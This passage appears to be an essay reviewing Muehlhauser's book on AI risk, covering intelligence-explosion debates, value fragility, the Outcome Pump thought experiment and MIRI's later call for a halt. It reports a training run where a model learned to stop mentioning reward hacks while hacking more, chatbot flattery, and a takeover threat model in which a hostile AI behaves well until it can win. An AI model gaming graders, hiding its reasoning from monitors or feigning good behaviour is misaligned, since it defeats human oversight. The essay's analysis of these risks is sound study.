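This arithmetic doesn't involve time. Ten rounds take ten months if each takes a month, and ten years if each takes a year. An explosion requires r to stay above one for long enough, while a fast takeoff also requires short rounds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) illustrates the difference with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that came out late. If all the neutrons had come out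 immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same 1.0006.

The length of a takeoff matters because people might use the time to respond. Hanson pointed out in the debate that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

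### Hanson's objections

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson says past trends are reason to watch for a transition to an economy that grows a hundred to a thousand times as fast. He says this transition would happen sometime in the next century and take several years. But he doubts that a single AI could go from unnoticed to ruling the world within weeks, mostly by improving itself.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, without having become especially productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answers that a mouse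 might make someone 10% better at some problems, but it can't design better mice. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he writes, we might have had "a situation on our hands". The reply is fair about the mouse, but it leaves open whether an AI's improvements to itself would be more like the mouse or the IQ gains.

Hanson also distrusts the mathematics. Yudkowsky compares spending a bond's interest, which makes your returns grow linearly (y = mt), with reinvesting it, which makes them grow exponentially (dy/dt = my). Hanson replies that an economy already contains several such loops, and that they usually add up to ordinary exponential growth because other factors limit them. Anyone who models only two factors that speed each other up can derive an explosion. Yudkowsky himself doubted that such equations could describe a self-improving AI.

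Hanson cares most about the disagreement over whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. He distinguishes a system's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the many smaller features and the knowledge it accumulates). If AI improves mainly through content, and developers share standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the rest behind. To pull far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful design insights, each helping it find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough".

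On this point Hanson has done better than Yudkowsky, who held that intelligence depended mostly on architecture and that architecture depended mostly on deep insights. Today's leading models are broadly similar networks, several companies make good ones, and much of their ability comes from training on an enormous amount of material. Hanson did not foresee this approach either. He admired Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people entered knowledge piece by piece.

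By 2016 Muehlhauser was calling Hanson "among the most informed critics" of a local explosion and had posted a list of fifteen of Hanson's objections. One is that progress in algorithms seems to depend on progress in hardware. If so, an AI would find it hard to improve quickly just by thinking. Muehlhauser replied "Definitely agree!" to a commenter who complained that Hanson's citations were weaker than his confident assertions.

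### Tools that already improve tools

Vinding thinks the loop is old, because people have always used their latest tools to make the next ones, and computers already do design work that no human could do. He quotes Ramez Naam, a software engineer, who gives Intel as an example. Intel's engineers use software to design faster chips, which then run better design software. Yet Naam observed in 2010 that Intel's growth had been slowing as the company got larger.

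Someone who believes in the explosion can answer that Intel's loop has always included human brains, which nobody has been able to speed up. Vinding replies that even with a million times as many agents writing software, chip production and energy would soon become the limits, and the question would become whether the whole economy can grow explosively. He adds that most machines already run at 15 to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody can double it more than a couple of times. This is a good argument against a takeoff in days, but a weaker one against a takeoff that lasts ten years, because people can build many chip factories and power stations in that time.

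Yudkowsky's fullest answer to such objections came out the same year as Muehlhauser's ebook. He uses k for the return on reinvested thinking and describes three possibilities. If k is below one, progress fizzles, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only a little more done than one, because useful discoveries become exponentially harder. If k is slightly above one, AIs join the economy and growth speeds up gradually, which he takes to be roughly Hanson's view. If k is far above one, a single AI can undergo an intelligence explosion. He favours this third possibility because civilization has grown this much without anyone being able to enlarge a brain or rewrite its basic algorithms, and an AI could reinvest its gains in both.

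He also argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains were not becoming drastically harder to find. The evidence is real, but it only covers brains up to the human level, and the question is what happens above it. Yudkowsky calls the size of the returns an open problem and asks everybody in the dispute to write down growth curves that history could contradict. His position is much more cautious than Good's "unquestionably", and including it would have improved Muehlhauser's chapter.

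### Whether people could bargain

For premise 4, Muehlhauser relies on the comparison with chimpanzees. In the 2012 paper, he and Salamon argue that people could offer the machines nothing that the machines could not produce more effectively themselves. The premise does not quite follow, because machines could be better than people at everything and still gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary, for example, still gains by employing him because it gives her more time for legal work. But the machines might pay less than people need to live on, and a machine that can take what it wants has no need to trade. So premise 4 depends more on whether anybody can restrain the machines than on how productive they are.

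Hanson thinks institutions might restrain AIs, because they would need laws to keep the peace among themselves and would find it hard to agree to exterminate people while keeping those laws intact. Yudkowsky thought it would be trivial for them to exclude slow and defenceless humans from the system. He also said in his exchange with Hanson that it is much easier to argue that no AI will outpace the other AIs than to argue that AIs together won't outpace people. This point supports premise 4 better than the chimpanzee example does. If he is right, the premise requires neither a fast takeoff nor a single winner.

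*2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"* reproduces in full Hanson's published reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon. Hanson considers the timing of AI mostly irrelevant to their concerns. He argues that their fear is an ancient one, because older generations have always had to live alongside younger, more powerful ones with different values. In his view, faster change makes this conflict worse, whether the descendants are machines or "biological meat". He calls people who would hold back progress until they had secured control of their descendants' values "value totalitarians", though he grants that their policy deserves consideration. A commenter replied that human generations rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate the one before. The commenter's argument is stronger, because Hanson's comparison is reassuring only if machines' values will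 differ from ours about as much as children's do.

### AI research by AI

AI agents now train other AI models. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, describes an experiment in which agents prepared data, launched training runs and decided what to change between runs. In 1,338 attempts, they completed 5,111 training runs and raised the models' average benchmark score from 10.4% to 23.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average rose from 22.0% to 41.4%.

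The agents did part of an AI researcher's job, which EURISKO never came close to doing. But a model that solves 22% of those problems is much weaker than an agent that can run a training job, so the agents were improving a system less capable than themselves. Learning anything about r would require testing whether the agents can build a better agent, and whether that agent can then make a bigger improvement than they did.

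Forethought, a research organisation, argues for a large acceleration without needing to know r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from trends that people were already driving. The computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI workers each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and human research effort became equal and the trends continued, the total would grow from 2 units to about 26 in a year. Forethought's researchers conclude that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They calculate that at that pace the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

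Their estimate depends heavily on AI effort reaching the human level and on extra effort producing extra discoveries. They also expect limits. Computing power for the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into shortages of electricity and other constraints. That would take about six years at the 4.5-fold yearly growth they report. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up least. AI research falls in between, since an agent can write code in minutes but may have to wait for chips to test an idea on a large model.

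## Human values and the case for Friendly AI

If machines will one day be able to win any contest with people, their goals matter a great deal. Muehlhauser discusses those goals in chapters eleven and twelve, just before the chapter on the intelligence explosion, and says what people should do about them in chapters fourteen and fifteen.

*No God to Save Us* (2012) returns to the loss of his faith. He writes that he later regained value, purpose, joy and love, but not the security of living in a world ruled by an all-powerful, benevolent being. He had expected God to step in before things became too horrible, as loving parents would stop a toddler from wandering in front of a car, though not to grant every wish. He illustrates a world without that protection with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky, who imagines a universe of pure mathematics in which each state follows from the one before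 by fixed rules and nobody checks whether the result is fair. Genghis Khan could murder a million people there and live more happily than most. Yudkowsky then asks whether this universe is starting to sound familiar, implying that it resembles ours.

Physics permits human extinction. Muehlhauser adds that people who don't rely on God may rely on democracy or technology instead, and he is right that neither guarantees our survival. But both are part of the physical world and have prevented some disasters, so unlike an imaginary protector, they affect the odds. Physics also permits a wonderful future, so Muehlhauser needs chapter twelve to show that a bad one is more likely.

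### The Outcome Pump

Muehlhauser's friend Niel once needed a bike the same day and asked his online assistant, who lived in India, to look for one. Her first list covered the whole world. He then asked for local bikes and got mostly expensive ones, asked for cheap ones and got children's bikes, and asked for adult ones and got bikes that needed repair. In *Value is Complex and Fragile*, Muehlhauser says people usually understand each other better than this because evolution gave them a common psychology, which lets them leave most of a request unsaid. A machine without that background would need every requirement stated, so a cake recipe would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

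The chapter's main example comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device containing a tiny time machine, which keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It isn't conscious and doesn't take instructions in English. In the example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you show the Pump her photograph and set it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body through the air, far from the building's centre, which meets the condition you set.

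Muehlhauser keeps much of Yudkowsky's wording but changes what happens next. In his version you press a Regret Button, which rolls back time, and ask again, this time specifying no explosion. Your mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts you ask for her to be sitting comfortably and unharmed in the chair next to you within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush into the house. One brings her out, and the other twelve die or suffer crippling injuries.

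In Yudkowsky's original, nobody manages to press the button. The Pump's makers have set it to avoid almost any outcome in which the user presses it, on the theory that this will keep the user happy. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes them. That outcome scores very well because the user died without pressing the button. Muehlhauser's firemen are a vivid addition, but by repairing the button he lost the better warning that a machine can pass a safety check by disabling whoever does the checking.

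Both writers conclude that value is complex. You had no explicit rule against sacrificing firemen, but when you saw them dead, you realized you hadn't wanted that. Muehlhauser therefore argues that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human value system. He doesn't think this system is infinite, and says that an AI with a complete map of your brain could in principle compute your judgements. Yudkowsky measures the system's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce every judgement you would make, which would be finite but long. This is a strong argument against trying to control an AI with one simple principle, such as maximizing happiness, but it bears much less on whether a machine could learn the long program from examples.

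### A mind without boredom

Human values are complex if it takes a lot of information to describe what people want, and fragile if leaving out some of that information has bad results. Neither claim implies the other. A digital photograph contains millions of bits and can still look fine if a few are wrong, while a phone number has only about ten digits, but a call won't reach the right person if one is wrong.

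To show how fragile human values are, Muehlhauser quotes Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). One hypothetical mind has almost all human values but no boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels as though it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. The quotation leaves out Yudkowsky's admission that he didn't know whether this last mind was possible.

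Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily see endless repetition as a waste, because an efficient agent explores only until it finds a good enough option and then mostly sticks to it. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of the particular way we evolved, and greater intelligence wouldn't give a machine the same desire.

The examples are persuasive, but each removes something enormous, and the book claims only that more than one such loss would by itself ruin everything. Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser says how the parts of value combine, which greatly affects how much is lost when one is missing. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients that share the same resources equally, and an AI leaves one out and divides the resources equally among the other nine. If the value of the future is the ten amounts multiplied together, it falls to zero. If it is the sum of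 their square roots, so that each ingredient has diminishing returns, the loss is 1 − √(9/10), or about 5%. Yudkowsky says a full defence of fragility would draw on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and Muehlhauser doesn't attempt one in his short chapter.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to state the claim more exactly. In his version, if two agents have slightly different values and one of them optimizes the future very intensely, the other will find the result almost worthless. He thinks the intensity matters. He also thinks the usual example of an AI that wants only paperclips is misleading, because its values differ from human values by much more than a little. An AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest, but had slightly skewed ideas of all three, might have to optimize very hard before its actions differed much from those of an AI that had them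 right. Carlsmith doesn't settle whether value is fragile and wants more rigorous work on the question.

He also separates fragility from the question of whether an AI would seize power. Fragility is mainly a reason to dislike what the AI would do afterwards. If taking over were very easy, even an AI that could get 99% of what it wanted under human rule might do it for the last 1%. If taking over were hard, fragility would also affect the AI's choice, since an AI that found a human future worthless would have more reason to take the risk.

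### Knowing and caring

Muehlhauser writes that a mind that didn't evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Language models have proved him wrong about that. If you ask one for a bike, it will interpret the request as meaning one that works and fits you. The model learned this common sense from human writing, without anyone programming it in.

MIRI's researchers had said it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and hard to get an AI to care about maximizing it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that the first problem was easier than MIRI had thought, because OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. One of his examples of MIRI's earlier view was a 2017 talk in which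 MIRI's Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI.

Yudkowsky responded to this kind of reading in a May 2024 note above his original post. He wrote that he had never argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values, and that the example wasn't about an AI. He said the complexity matters because of what people would have to get the machine to *want*. This is a fair defence of his own post, but not of Muehlhauser's sentence, which is about knowing.

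Barnett's case is also limited because GPT-4's answers to ordinary moral questions did not test how a function performs when a powerful machine searches for whatever scores highest. A function can rate ordinary outcomes well and still fail under such a search, which will tend to find the places where the function is wrong.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) separates outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which means getting any chosen goal into it at all. The book is mostly about outer alignment. Its superintelligence does "what we wished for instead of what we wanted". MIRI still considers that problem unsolved, but now calls inner alignment the more fundamental one, because developers are nowhere near being able to make a superintelligence pursue a goal they choose. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well without having the goal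 its trainers intended. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and produced people who like junk food.

Google reported an example in October 2026 that resembles Yudkowsky's Regret Button. Developers often train a model by having a program grade its work, and the model may learn to get good grades without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty mostly taught the model to stop writing about its hacks. The model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to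 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

That run did not produce a released model, and cheating for a better grade is much less serious than seizing power. But a model that writes about a shortcut and then takes it has the relevant knowledge and doesn't act on it. Yudkowsky's note describes this gap between knowing and acting.

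Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) gives evidence on the other side. Today's models learn from human text, and when they have acted against people's interests, their motives haven't been very alien. Chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people using them. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once behaved like a jealous girlfriend, but developers found ways to make open hostility very rare. Collier agrees that the same methods may not work on much more capable systems. Premise 5 therefore survives, but in a different form from the book's. People have made good progress on conveying what they want, but they still can't confirm that a machine has adopted it as its goal.

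### A race between two kinds of research

In *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, Muehlhauser proposes differential intellectual progress, which means advancing risk-reducing knowledge faster than risk-increasing knowledge. He says that safety research is losing a race against capability research, and writes that "our first superhuman AI must be a safe superhuman AI". He gives four examples of the technical problems that safety researchers need to solve.

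One problem concerns self-modification. An agent that rewrites itself should be confident that the new version will serve its goals at least as well. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. Under the theorem, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy, because it would then have to prove false statements too. As a result, an agent that accepts a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves is true can't accept one that uses the same proof system. It could accept one with a weaker system, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before.

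Another problem is that a machine's goals may refer to things that turn out not to exist. Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. If a machine built to maximize caloric learned better physics, it would have nothing definite to aim at. Muehlhauser wants goals that stay intact when an agent's ontology, its list of what exists, changes.

Muehlhauser also asks how to work out a good set of goals from people's conflicting wants. Better algorithms might learn such goals. Alternatively, people might have to think about their preferences for a very long time, until their principles agreed with their judgements about particular cases. That might require running copies of human brains on computers, and the knowledge needed to build those copies could first help somebody build a dangerous AI.

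The remaining problem is what to do if nobody has settled which values are right by the time AI arrives. Muehlhauser mentions Bostrom's Parliamentary Model, in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

The problems of self-modification and changing ontologies look most urgent if people build an agent around explicit proofs and explicitly stated goals, which isn't how today's developers work. Learning human preferences is now an ordinary part of training a language model. Muehlhauser recommends that readers who aren't researchers donate to MIRI, which he was running, or to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and persuade AI researchers, philanthropists, "smart young people" and people in power to take safety seriously.

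Muehlhauser didn't anticipate that AI might help with safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to correct ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

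All ten failures already had public benchmarks, though, so the agents could see whether a change had helped. Muehlhauser's four problems have no such benchmarks, so somebody has to judge which approach is promising.

The lack of a score is a problem for premise 6. Much capability research has scores that an agent can try to raise, while some of the most important safety research doesn't. AI help may therefore speed up both kinds of research and leave safety further behind.

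### Utopia

*Engineering Utopia* describes what people could gain if safety research succeeded. Pain, ageing and death would be optional. Tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom would make food and housing as plentiful as air. A person could spend a lifetime in a simulation of Pandora, the world of the film *Avatar*. Muehlhauser calls these gains a bare minimum and expects the real outcome to be completely different.

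On the discussion page, one reader warned that "a life without pain" would make many people think of losing sad music, and suggested promising an end to *involuntary* suffering and keeping death voluntary. Another objected to the statement that people once couldn't expect to live much past thirty, because infant deaths pulled the average down and those who survived childhood often lived much longer. Chapter twelve treats a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything as a ruined future. A lifetime in a fake Pandora comes close to that unless the people one meets there are real, so there is some tension between the two chapters.

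A reader of chapter fourteen was harsher about the plan for getting there, writing, "I hope you realize how hopeless this sounds". He argued that the harm from energy production builds up slowly, and that people have had decades to respond but have mostly failed. AI would arrive "in a heartbeat by comparison", so he thought it naive to expect that anyone could prevent, control or even guide it.

### From building it first to stopping everyone

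MIRI eventually became almost as pessimistic about the book's plan. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked on the kind of foundational mathematics Muehlhauser had listed. By 2020, according to MIRI's own history, its leaders doubted that this work or anybody else's would succeed in time. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

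In *The Problem*, MIRI puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't act aggressively soon. It wants them to build an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the hardware and restricting the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and then to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until somebody knows how to align one. Yudkowsky and Soares, by then MIRI's president, made the same case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In her essay reviewing the book, Collier reports that they would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring, at a time when the largest training runs used tens of thousands.

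Muehlhauser barely considered a halt to AI development. He compares humanity to a boulder balanced on a mountain peak and writes that "we cannot stay where we are". Short of extinction, he imagines scientific progress stopping only under a stable worldwide dictatorship, which he thinks unlikely. MIRI now proposes a halt. This is compatible with differential progress, since slowing capability research also helps safety research catch up, but it replaces Muehlhauser's hope of building a safe superintelligence first.

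Collier takes the risk of superintelligence seriously but finds the 2025 book weak. She argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on a fast takeoff, which they hardly defend. If AI improves more gradually, researchers can learn from each generation and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. She also notes that in 2006 Yudkowsky thought people would design an AI's mind by hand and expected it to have alien goals, and that he now expects alien goals because people don't design it. To her, this suggests that the evidence has little effect on his conclusion.

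Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff. *The Problem* partly defends that answer. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first time that it could take over, and its good behaviour before then is weak evidence, because a hostile system would also behave well while it was too weak to win. That is a real difficulty, but the earlier evidence still has some value. Researchers who had watched their methods succeed or fail over several generations of AI would know far more than researchers facing a superintelligence that appeared in a week. Collier's objection is therefore a strong argument against the claim that extinction is nearly certain, but a much weaker one against being able to stop AI development.

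Some people accept part of MIRI's programme. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly supports the off switch but expresses some doubts about a long halt. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a grim 2025 forecast of AI development, thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. The group proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). MIRI thinks solving alignment could easily take several generations of researchers.
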